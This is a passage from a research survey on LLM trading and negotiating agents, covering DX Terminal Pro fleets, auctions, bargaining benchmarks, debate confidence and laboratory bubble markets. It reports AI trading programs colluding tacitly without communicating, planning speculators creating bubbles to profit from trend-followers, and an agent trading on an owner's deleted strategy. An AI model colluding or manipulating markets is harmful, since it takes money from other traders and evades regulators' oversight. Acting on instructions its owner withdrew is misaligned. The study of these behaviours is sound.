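DXRG tried to reduce liquidations by requiring each agent to calculate and state its liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. The agents did so in only 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and their position sizes did not change. The calculation could have little effect because the owner's settings already determined the leverage.

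Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. This doesn't show that stating the distance was harmful, because Barton and colleagues think the agents stated it mainly when they were about to trade aggressively. Because they didn't randomly assign the requirement to state the distance, they can't tell how it would have affected an agent that was free to choose its own leverage.

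Automatic orders worked better. Barton and colleagues compared each position's actual result with what it would have earned with two orders attached from the start, to sell after either a 2% loss or a 4% gain. (For a short position, the directions are reversed.) The orders would have improved the average result by 39 basis points, with a margin of error from 21 to 57 basis points. That is 0.39% of the position's value, or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

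About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. A 2% stop on a $5,000 position limits the loss to about $100, instead of the whole $1,000 of collateral. The other positions also improved, by an average of 17 basis points. But the system did not always place the orders. In one 48-hour period, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without protection.

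Even so, none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested made the fleet profitable. The best one lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, with a margin of error from a loss of 25 to a gain of 8. Opening and closing a position cost 11 basis points in fees, so an agent with no edge would lose about as much. Good exit rules seem to have removed the damage from leverage, but the agents were still paying fees to trade without useful information.

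The gain also may not recur. If prices moved purely at random, stop orders would make losses smaller and more frequent without changing the average result. An average gain therefore means that losing positions tended to keep losing during those weeks. In a market where prices often recover, the same orders could make the average result worse.

Barton and colleagues also argue that the agents failed to keep profits they could have had. Within 24 hours of opening, 43.2% of positions were at some point ahead by 3% or more, and about half of those closed at a loss. But given the volatility in each of the six groups, random price movements alone would bring about 42% of positions to a 3% gain within a day. Many agents also held positions for only a few hours, so some of these gains must have come after they had sold.

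### How much of this was overconfidence

Neither paper reports the agents' stated probabilities, which would be the best evidence of overconfidence. The agents did take positions that were too large for their edge and make trades that cost more than their expected gain. But owners set the leverage and the trading frequency, and an agent with no edge does both whenever it trades.

The best-supported part of the explanation is that the agents had no edge. Barton and colleagues looked for an edge across eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of agents, and found no group whose gain was clearly more than luck. Giving the agents far more background material did not help, and neither did advice from a separate research agent.

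A stronger model might not have helped either. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the second fleet with two Qwen models and Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In another test, where the models had to trade, their choices were no better than random. When the same situation was repeated, the Qwen models changed their choice of contract or direction about 90 to 95% of the time, and Claude 35% of the time. A model that picks a different trade on almost every attempt probably hasn't found useful information in the data, even if it sounds sure of each trade.

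Overconfidence could still explain why agents without an edge traded at all. On most turns they were free to do nothing, and often did. When they traded, they acted as if a recent rise was worth more than the fee, which it wasn't. But they may have just been following instructions to trade often or to follow trends. In the second fleet, an owner's written strategy could override the frequency slider, so that agents traded much more often than the slider was set for. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

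In an early test, prompts that encouraged restraint improved the agents' scores, a result Barton and colleagues consider provisional. The agents may have been overconfident, or they may have had accurate beliefs and been following instructions to trade. DXRG would need the agents' stated probabilities to distinguish between these explanations.

The owners may have been overconfident too. Someone who chooses the highest trading frequency for a trend-following agent probably expects trends to continue, and the agent then trades on that belief hundreds of times. On DX Terminal Pro, owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who told their agents to outperform or pick winners. Among the 87 owners who never chatted with their agents and used only the sliders and strategy form, 41% made a profit. These owners may already have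 been more experienced or more cautious, so it is unclear how much their instructions helped.

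## Agents in auctions and negotiations

Nobody knew what the tokens on DX Terminal Pro were worth, so it is hard to say how wrong the agents were about them. In an auction experiment, researchers set the item's value and the accuracy of each bidder's information, so they can calculate what a bidder should offer.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them. Each has its own estimate of the value, and the estimates are right on average. But the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of ten estimates is usually too high. If every company bid its own estimate, the winner would usually lose money. Economists call this the winner's curse.

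Suppose each bidder's estimate of an item's value is off by up to ε in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The highest of n estimates then exceeds the value by (n − 1)/(n + 1) × ε on average, which is 0.82ε for ten bidders. If the winner pays its own bid, calibrated bidders should each bid ε below their estimate, and the winner gains 0.18ε on average. If all ten believe their errors are half as large as they are, they bid only ε/2 below their estimates, and the winner loses 0.32ε on average. For an oil field worth $100 million and an ε of $10 million, this overconfidence raises the average winning bid from $98.2 million to $103.2 million.

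| Bidders | Average error of the highest estimate | Winner's gain if all are calibrated | Winner's gain if all believe their errors are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33ε | 0.67ε | 0.17ε |
| 3 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε | 0 |
| 5 | 0.67ε | 0.33ε | −0.17ε |
| 10 | 0.82ε | 0.18ε | −0.32ε |

These figures ignore a small boundary term, which slightly raises the best bid for an estimate near the lowest value the item could have.

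The overconfident bidders in this example understand the winner's curse, but they lose money because they underestimate their own error and so correct for it too little. Their losses go to the seller, not to a better-informed rival. A calibrated bidder who faced nine of them and still bid ε below its estimate would never lose money, but it would win only about one auction in 180. It also couldn't profit from their mistake, because an auction offers no way to bet that the price is too high.

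### Language models as bidders

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in auctions of this kind. The item was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder's estimate could be off by up to $20 either way. The prompt gave both ranges and told the model to maximise its expected profit. All bidders in an auction ran on the same model, and each bid once, without feedback.

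The most detailed results are for GPT-4o in auctions with four to seven bidders. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit | Winner's average profit, second-price | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | +$1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | +$0.07 | 46% |
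| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

If these auctions used the same ranges as the main experiment, the item was worth $24.50 on average. In that case, the average winning bid in the first-price auctions with six or seven bidders was about $30, more than the item could be worth.

The estimates in this experiment were also nearly useless. An estimate between $9 and $40 is equally likely whatever the item's value, and about 78% of estimates fall in that range. A bidder who received one should have ignored it and relied on the stated range of values. GPT-4o seems to have given its estimates too much weight, which fits the definition of overconfidence. But the prompt stated how inaccurate the estimates were, so the model may have failed to work out the implications. Shah and colleagues asked the model for a bidding plan and a bid, but not for its beliefs about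 the item's value.

People make similar mistakes. According to Shah and colleagues, winners in Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. GPT-4o lost more, and its losses also grew with the number of bidders. The dollar amounts are only roughly comparable because laboratory auctions differ in their values and rules.

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the test, bid almost perfectly when it knew exactly what the item was worth to it. In the common-value auctions, its average error was still 30% of the theoretical benchmark under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, compared with 48% and 18% for people. This measure does not distinguish bids that were too high from bids that were too low. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

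A general urge to win doesn't explain GPT-4o's losses well. In second-price auctions with known item values, 81% of its incorrect bids were too low, whereas people's were mostly too high. In first-price auctions with known values, however, 86% of its incorrect bids were too high.

It is unclear whether models learn to avoid the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback over 15 rounds and found no improvement. But GPT-4o's errors in that test were about 25% in first-price auctions and 14% in second-price auctions, far below its 60% and 41% in common-value auctions. The test therefore probably used items whose value each bidder knew, where the winner's curse does not occur.

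### Bargaining over a hidden limit

In a negotiation, the buyer has a highest price it will pay and the seller has a lowest price it will accept, and neither knows the other's limit. For example, suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and can make one final offer, and the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $40 and $80. The best offer is $70, which the seller accepts 75% of the time, so the buyer gains $22.50 on average.

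An overconfident buyer who is sure that the seller's limit lies between $55 and $65 offers $65. It pays $5 less when it gets a deal, but the seller accepts only 62.5% of the time, and the buyer's average gain falls to $21.88. The mistake costs the buyer about 60 cents and the seller about $3.40 on average. Anyone who looked only at the agreed prices would think this buyer was the better negotiator. A stubborn agent can also gain if the other side expects it to hold firm and gives way, as a single calibrated rival did in the trading model.

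*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each pair negotiated over the same 600 products, with up to ten rounds per product, and the seller named the first price. The table covers the 400 products for which the most the buyer could pay was above the least the seller could accept. A model's share is the fraction of the gap between those two prices that it won when the pair reached a deal.

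| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

o3 lost few deals by bargaining aggressively. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. An agent that believed its first price was realistic would probably not have lowered it so quickly, so the high opening looks more like a tactic than overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the least as a seller and had the lowest deal rate, but its larger share more than made up for the lost deals.

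The trade-off between price and deal rate was clearer in training. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the Qwen models' share but reduced their deal rate. Further training against GPT-4.1 restored the deal rate but reversed some of the gain in share.

For the other 200 products, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal meant a loss for one side. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Both models knew their limits but gave in to pressure, and o3 profited at their expense. Their losses therefore did not come from overconfidence or a lack of information.

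### Beliefs about the other side

None of those results include what the agents believed. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for their beliefs in every round. Each model negotiated 1,800 times with a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and stance (from conciliatory to aggressive) were hidden.

When a deal was possible, 12 of the models reached one at least 95% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 52% of the time. The share of the available surplus that those 12 gained varied much more, from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. If those 12 models were overconfident about their opponents' limits, this rarely prevented a deal.

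The error in every leading model's beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds of negotiation, although each offer and message gave the model more evidence. Most of the error concerned the opponent's stance. The measure combines overconfidence with ignorance, so it can't show whether the models became too sure of themselves.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities a perfect reasoner would have calculated from the same evidence. This resembles replacing a trader's stated probabilities with its actual hit rates. The exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap between the model's results and those of a near-optimal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Telling the models the hidden facts helped all three much more. Correcting overconfidence alone would therefore probably have closed less than a fifth of the gap for these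 models, unless they made poor use of the probabilities they received.

Accurate beliefs did not guarantee good results. Grok had the smallest belief error of the 13 models but won only 60% of the surplus. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that agents understood the other side's preferences well but gained little from that knowledge.

Small mistakes can add up when an agent has to pay its own costs. In a version of TERMS-Bench where merchants carried their cash from one negotiation to the next, the five strongest models survived every session, but Grok went bankrupt in one of four sessions and GPT-4o-mini in half of its sessions. In a related test of single deals, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of negotiations, yet about a third of the deals it made lost money. Overconfidence alone would not explain why it was both too cautious and too generous.

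### Unequal agents and crowded markets

Differences in ability can move money between users even if every agent is calibrated. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested buyer and seller agents in simulated consumer markets and found that users with weaker agents lost significant amounts to stronger ones. Some negotiations also deadlocked because the buyer kept demanding a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price. Either overconfidence about the seller's limit or an instruction to bargain hard could cause this.

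Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how high demand was. Swapping which company's model was the seller shifted 7 to 18 percentage points of the surplus between the two sides. But the prompt's instruction on how patient to be had the strongest influence, accounting for 90% of the explained variation.

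Competition can also turn a good bargaining strategy into a bad one. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated in parallel. In a final matching step, a shipper could drop an agreed deal for a cheaper one. One carrier agent, which was not a language model, had learned to bargain only in isolated pairs. When shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations in which it found a customer fell from 62% to 16%. It had never trained against rivals that could undercut it, so it acted as if its bargaining position were stronger than it was.

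de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine fairly small language models against the two strongest conventional programs. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of them found a match only 2.5% of the time because it took more than 90 seconds to answer on the researchers' computer, so confidence had nothing to do with its failure.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents for customers and businesses find each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete a purchase. The customers and businesses are synthetic, which lets researchers measure how much each customer gains and how easily others can manipulate the agents. Researchers could also study overconfidence there by asking each agent what it expects before it agrees to a deal.

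### Growing confidence in debates

An agent would negotiate poorly if it grew more confident each time the other side refused. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found a similar pattern in debates, where models grew more confident as the debate went on. The study paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

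Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied much more.

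Differences in ability don't explain the result. When models debated copies of themselves and knew their opponent was equally capable, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

The timing of the questions may have contributed. Each model gave its rating after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, so its latest argument was always unanswered. That doesn't justify the increase, because the model could have allowed for the speech its opponent was also writing. The share of speeches it had read that were its own also fell, from all of them after the opening to three out of five at the end.

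Prasad and Nguyen could not measure accuracy directly, because their AI judges often disagreed and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The evidence for overconfidence holds regardless of the judges' verdicts, since two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning. Prompting models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise in their confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

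The result applies only partly to bargaining. Both sides can gain from a deal, so two negotiators can both expect to do well without contradicting each other. A refusal is also stronger evidence than a counter-argument. If a seller turns down $65 at its last chance to make a deal, its minimum price is almost certainly higher. Earlier in a negotiation, the seller may be holding out for a better offer, so an overconfident buyer can more easily dismiss the refusal as a tactic.

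In TERMS-Bench, the agents' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds. This is consistent with the debate result but does not confirm it, because the benchmark measures the error in those beliefs, not the agents' confidence in them. The high deal rates suggest that any growth in confidence seldom stopped the stronger models from reaching an agreement. It may still have led them to hold out for too long, which would do more harm in a market where prices move or rivals can take the deal first.

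## Speculators who profit from trend-following agents

When an overconfident bidder overpays in an auction, the seller gets the money. In a market with an order book, the venue gets some of an agent's losses through fees, and market makers get some through the spread. Speculators can get some too if they can predict what the agents will buy next.

Suppose a share has a midpoint price of $9.90, the spread is 4 cents and each order carries a 1-cent fee. A speculator expects agents to buy whatever is rising, so it buys at $9.92. The midpoint rises to $10.00, an agent buys at $10.02, and the speculator sells at $9.98. The midpoint then falls back to $9.90 and the agent sells at $9.88. Including fees, the agent loses 16 cents, of which market makers receive 8, the venue 4 and the speculator 4.

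The speculator gets only a quarter of the money because it also pays the spread and the fees. If the midpoint had risen by 5 cents instead of 10, the speculator would have lost a cent. The market makers may not keep all of their 8 cents, since they lose money to informed traders.

Records of real agents show the fees they paid much more clearly than their other losses. On DX Terminal Pro, other vaults probably gained much of what the losing vaults lost, but Barton and colleagues did not examine whether the winners had predicted other agents' orders or were lucky.

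### Buying before the trend-followers

Friedman argued that speculators who destabilise prices lose money. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues found an exception in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1989; journal version 1990). If some traders buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, informed speculators can profit by buying first. Their purchases cause the price rise that draws in the trend-followers.

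Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model in a simple form. For example, everyone might at first expect an asset to pay $100. At date 1, speculators learn that it will pay $110 on average. Passive investors, who buy when the price is below the value they expect and sell when it is above, learn this only at date 2. The asset pays out at date 3, and the exact amount is uncertain until then.

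At date 2, trend-followers buy half a unit for every $1 the price rose between dates 0 and 1. The speculators and passive investors together sell them one unit for every $1 the price is above $110. They sell short, which means they owe the buyer the payout.

| Date | What happens | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No news | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | Speculators learn the news | $100 | $120 |
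| 2 | Passive investors learn it, trend-followers react | $110 | $120 |
| 3 | The asset pays out | $110 on average | $110 on average |

If speculators pushed the price to $110 at date 1, trend-followers would buy 5 units at date 2, which the others would sell only at $115. Speculators who foresee this will pay up to $115 at date 1. But that price would attract more trend-followers and raise the date 2 price to $117.50, and so on. The process stops at $120, when the prices at the two dates are equal.

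The trend-followers therefore buy 10 units at $120 and lose $100 on average. Without speculators, the price would not have moved at date 1, so they would have bought nothing and lost nothing.

In general, if the others sell a units for each $1 of overpricing and trend-followers buy b units for each $1 of price rise, the price moves by a/(a − b) times the change the news justifies. This multiple grows quickly as b approaches a. If trend-followers bought 0.8 units per $1 instead of 0.5, the price would reach $150 and they would lose $1,600.

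The speculators all learn the news at once, and competition pushes the price straight to $120. They also sell at $120, so they don't profit from the rise. They and the passive investors profit instead from being short at date 2, and they share the $100 in proportion to their numbers. Part of this profit is payment for risk, because the asset might pay much more than $110. Arnold and Brunner cite an argument by Loewenstein and Willard that a price above expected value is therefore not necessarily a bubble.

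Speculators can also protect trend-followers. Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payout and let trend-followers react only to the latest price change. With the same numbers and no speculators, the price goes from $100 to $110 and then $115. Trend-followers buy 5 units at $115 and lose $25. With speculators, the price goes to $110 as soon as the news arrives and stays there. Trend-followers buy and sell at $110, so they break even. They are out of the market before the payout, so nobody demands a premium for taking the other side. The effect of speculators on trend-followers thus depends on how long trend-followers keep reacting to an old price rise.

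### When the herd's orders predict more orders

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, puts fees, market makers and speculators into one model. Traders exchange a token against a pool, as on DX Terminal Pro. Herd-followers buy after each price rise and sell after each fall. Speculators called riders trade in the same direction, close their positions one period later and pay a fee. A rider's average profit is

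(price impact of the herd's orders) × (chance that the price keeps moving the same way) − fee

In Aldridge's main example, the herd moves the price by 0.3 times the typical size of a price move caused by news, and the fee is 0.2 on the same scale. A speculator who rides the trend alone has a 62% chance that it continues and earns 0.185 on average before the fee, which is less than the fee. More riders make the trend more likely to continue, which brings more herd orders. Riding becomes profitable once the riders trade about 70% as much as the herd.

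Simulated traders that learned from their profits therefore ended up with either almost no riders or almost all riders. When 15% of them started as riders, fewer than 1% ended as riders. When 40% started as riders, 98% ended as riders, and the average run of falling prices lengthened from 2.6 to 3.6 periods.

Betting against the herd always loses money in this model unless someone pays the trader to do it. Market makers can do it because they earn the spread. The herd's orders harm them as much as informed orders do, because a purchase by the herd predicts more purchases even though the herd has no information about value. In one example, market makers stay until riders trade about 1.7 times as much as the herd, then all leave at once and return only when that ratio falls below 0.7.

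Higher fees increase what the venue earns from each trade but can drive out the riders. On DX Terminal Pro, buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5%. By Aldridge's formula, even if the trend was certain to continue, riding it would have been profitable only if the herd added more than about 2.3% to the pool's ETH in one period.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies simulated speculators that, unlike Aldridge's riders, know what the asset is worth. They don't know the noise traders' orders, and they trade with a market maker and with long-term investors who pay little attention to news. Each speculator is a Q-learning program, not a language model. It keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation, and updates the table after every trade. It aims to maximise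 current profit plus discounted future profit.

Informed traders lose part of their profit by competing with each other. In the earlier calculation with a shared signal, two calibrated traders earned 1/9 of a unit each, but they would have earned 1/8 each if each had placed half of a lone trader's order. Ten traders who colluded this way would triple their total profit. Dou and colleagues found that Q-learners often trade cautiously enough to earn more than they would under competition, without communicating or being told to collude.

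*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways that trading programs come to collude. When there is little noise trading, the programs learn that a large order will push the price past a threshold and cause the others to trade aggressively, which makes the order unprofitable in the long run. When there is a lot of noise trading, they try aggressive trades, lose money by bad luck and stop trying them. Collusion did not emerge at noise levels in between.

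Collusion caused by bad luck resembles underconfidence. In the earlier model with fixed price impact, two traders with belief ratios of 0.75 place exactly the orders a cartel would choose. Overconfidence has the opposite effect. When speculators collude, the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect less of what they know, so anyone who needs to trade bears the cost.

### Speculators that plan ahead

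The same researchers then gave the speculators the ability to plan. The new programs estimate how their current trades will change the market they face later. They share that market with trend-followers and with arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capital. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises this work, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) also covers it.

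When trend-following is strong, the speculators learn to create bubbles. After good news, they buy heavily at once, pushing the price above the asset's value. Trend-followers buy too, and the speculators sell to them as the price falls back. They can also do the reverse after bad news. These speculators are planners, and they gain by trading more, at the trend-followers' expense. Goldstein reports that the simpler Q-learners did not behave this way. They gained by trading less. The speculators' trading makes prices more volatile, and the reversals look like crashes.

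This is harder to coordinate than holding back, because each speculator would prefer to sell before the others at the top of a bubble. A speculator that fails to buy is also hard to punish, because if no large bubble forms, the others have little to take away from it. The planners overcame both problems with a more complex version of the price-threshold rules, again without communicating. In the 1990 model, by contrast, the price overshoots even though the speculators compete.

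Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets, because a program does not behave differently when it is in an experiment. That removes one common objection to laboratory studies, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. A Q-learner finds its strategy by trial and error, and errors in a live market cost money. Real trend-followers may also run out of money or change their behaviour before the speculators have learned to exploit them.

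### What limits exploitation

A speculator can exploit agents only if it can predict their orders, which is easier when the agents share a prompt. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) found that prompts can push language-model traders into following trends, and DXRG's second fleet favoured the three biggest gainers listed in its prompt. A speculator who knew about the list could try to push a contract into the top three. False news that reached many agents at once could serve the same purpose.

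An outsider who doesn't know the prompt has to detect the pattern from prices. Aldridge calculates that if the herd's effect on the price is a tenth of the typical news move, the outsider needs at least 80 periods of data to be 95% certain whether traders are following or opposing recent moves, and up to about 2,700 with a simple test. With five-minute periods, that is between 7 hours and 9 days, and the owners may have changed their agents' instructions by then.

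The agents must also trade enough to make exploiting them worthwhile. DXRG's agents made 290 entries in the third-biggest gainer at about $5,000 each, or roughly $1.5 million in total, spread over many contracts and mostly simulated. Customers' agents at Robinhood hold over $250 million, but they can spread it across thousands of stocks. Taking 10% of it a year would earn speculators $25 million before costs, and the cost of moving the price of a large company's stock could easily exceed the gain.

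Finally, the speculator has to sell before the agents do, and its own sales push the price down. If the agents stop buying before it has sold, it is left with an overpriced asset. This risk is greater with a small token than with bitcoin, although a small token's price is easier to push up.

Competition can reduce the trend-followers' losses. If speculators and passive investors in the 1990 model's example were willing to sell twice as much for each $1 of overpricing, the price would rise to only $113.33, and the trend-followers would lose $22 instead of $100. In Aldridge's model, however, riding becomes more profitable as more traders do it. Nobody in that model knows what the token is worth, so nobody sells it for being overpriced. Overconfident agents may therefore be easier to exploit in memecoins than in stocks, where other traders can estimate the value and bet against a bubble.

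The law may be a weaker limit on collusion. Goldstein notes that regulators look for evidence of communication or intent, and learning algorithms can coordinate without either.

### Evidence from live markets

Aldridge did not measure speculators' profits against language-model agents in a live market, and neither did Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Goldstein says no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so measuring them on an ordinary exchange would be difficult.

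Aldridge reports how predictable real prices were for three cryptocurrencies between March 2024 and February 2026. If prices tend to continue in the same direction, the variance of two-hour returns is more than twice that of one-hour returns. The ratio of the two-hour variance to twice the one-hour variance was 1.010 to 1.017, not clearly different from 1. Even if 1.017 reflects a real pattern, a 1% rise in one hour would predict a further rise of only 0.017% in the next. Opening and closing a position on Hyperliquid costs 0.09% in fees, about five times as much. Speculators might still find predictable orders over shorter periods or in less liquid tokens.

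DX Terminal Pro would be a better place to look, because the blockchain records every trade and language-model agents made all of them. A researcher could identify the vaults that bought FEET before the rush on 1 March and sold during it, then check whether the same vaults also bought early in other rushes. If they did so more often than by chance, their profits would give a first estimate of how much agents made by anticipating the herd. The owners' instructions would help show whether they had planned to trade this way.

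## Price bubbles in laboratory markets of language models

In a laboratory market, researchers decide what an asset pays and tell the traders, so its fundamental value is known, unlike that of the memecoins on DX Terminal Pro. If the price still rises far above that value, a lack of information about the asset can't explain it.

### A share whose value everyone knows

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) created the standard version of this experiment. Traders start with cash and shares and trade for 15 or 30 periods. After each period, every share pays a random dividend, and all traders know the odds. *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, by Porter and Smith, describes a 15-period version in which the average dividend is 24 cents, so a share is worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last dividend.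 The experimenters announce the share's current value before every period.

Fourteen of 22 experiments still produced a bubble followed by a crash. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 such markets and found that first-time traders typically pushed the price to two or three times the shares' value. Each share changed hands nearly six times. Executives and stock dealers did no better than students, and bubbles formed even when the dividend was fixed. Experience reduced bubbles most, and groups that had already traded together in two such markets kept prices close to value.

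Several experiments with language models use a variant in which a share's value stays constant. Each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 units of cash per period, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After the last period, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so at a price of 14, shares and cash earn the same on average.

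An agent that buys a share for 20 with ten periods left and keeps it ends up with 22.80 on average, including interest on the dividends. It would have had 32.58 if it had kept the cash. The purchase can only pay off if someone else later buys the share at a high enough price, so economists call a price well above 14 a bubble. Caution can't explain such a price, because a cautious trader would pay less than 14 for a share with a risky dividend.

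### Paying for the chance to resell

In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2002, final version 2003), Scheinkman and Xiong show how overconfidence can cause a bubble. In their model, nobody can sell short, and two groups of traders see the same information about an asset. Each group overestimates the accuracy of a different part of that information. Each also knows what the other thinks and believes the other is wrong.

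Suppose both groups value a share at $100 today. Tomorrow, each group will see news from the source it trusts and raise its valuation to $110 if the news is good or cut it to $90 if the news is bad. Good and bad news are equally likely, and each group's news is independent of the other's. The more optimistic group then buys, so the price will be $110 unless both groups get bad news, which happens a quarter of the time. The average price tomorrow is therefore $105, so traders will pay $105 today for a share that all of them value at $100.

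They pay the extra $5 for the chance to resell to the other group when it is more optimistic. If each group trusted its source so much that its valuation moved by $20 instead of $10, the extra payment would be $10. Calibrated traders would give both sources the right weight, agree on the value and pay $100.

The ban on short selling matters because pessimists could otherwise push the price down. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, credit the resale argument to Harrison and Kreps, who showed in 1978 that it works for disagreement from any source, so a bubble does not prove that traders are overconfident.

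Trading costs do little to prevent bubbles in this model. A small tax greatly reduces trading, but in Scheinkman and Xiong's numerical example, a tax of just over 1% shrinks the bubble by only about 10%. In laboratory markets, by contrast, a fee of 20 cents per trade made bubbles smaller but did not clearly reduce trading. However, that fee was nearly as large as the average dividend, and Porter and Smith had only two such markets with first-time traders. Allowing short selling did not shrink laboratory bubbles.

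The model also doesn't fit the laboratory market exactly. The model's traders disagree about what the asset will pay out, whereas laboratory traders who know that a share is worth 14 can only disagree about what others will pay for it. If they are overconfident, it must be about how well they can predict the other traders or sell before the price falls.

### Models that mostly priced near value

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran the constant-value experiment for 30 periods with six models. They ran three markets for each model, with 20 copies of that model in each market. The table shows the typical pricing error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14.

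| Traders | Typical pricing error |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price in 19 markets) | 20.7 |

Even GPT-3.5's error was only a quarter of the human error. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, while GPT-3.5's prices kept rising without a crash. Gemini's prices first fell well below 14, although an agent could have profited by buying shares at those prices and holding them. Henning and colleagues suspect that Gemini did not understand the task.

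Four copies of each model also traded together in the same market. In two of three runs the price stayed near 14, and in the third there was a smaller bubble than people typically produce. Very little money changed hands overall. Trading only moves cash between agents, so the average final portfolio of about 679 units is what each agent would have had without trading. The best model, Mistral, finished 1.6% above this average, and the worst, Grok-2, finished 1.5% below it.

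### Fourteen models, from no bubble to large ones

Ouyang and Sui used nearly the same market with 14 models and 20 periods. Each single-model market again had 20 copies of one model, while the mixed markets had 12 agents from each of two models. Ouyang and Sui told the agents in the instructions that the share was always worth exactly 14. In each period, every agent updated its notes on plans and lessons, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead, and placed orders.

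| Model | Pricing error, single model | Pricing error, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Cogito V2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
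| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |

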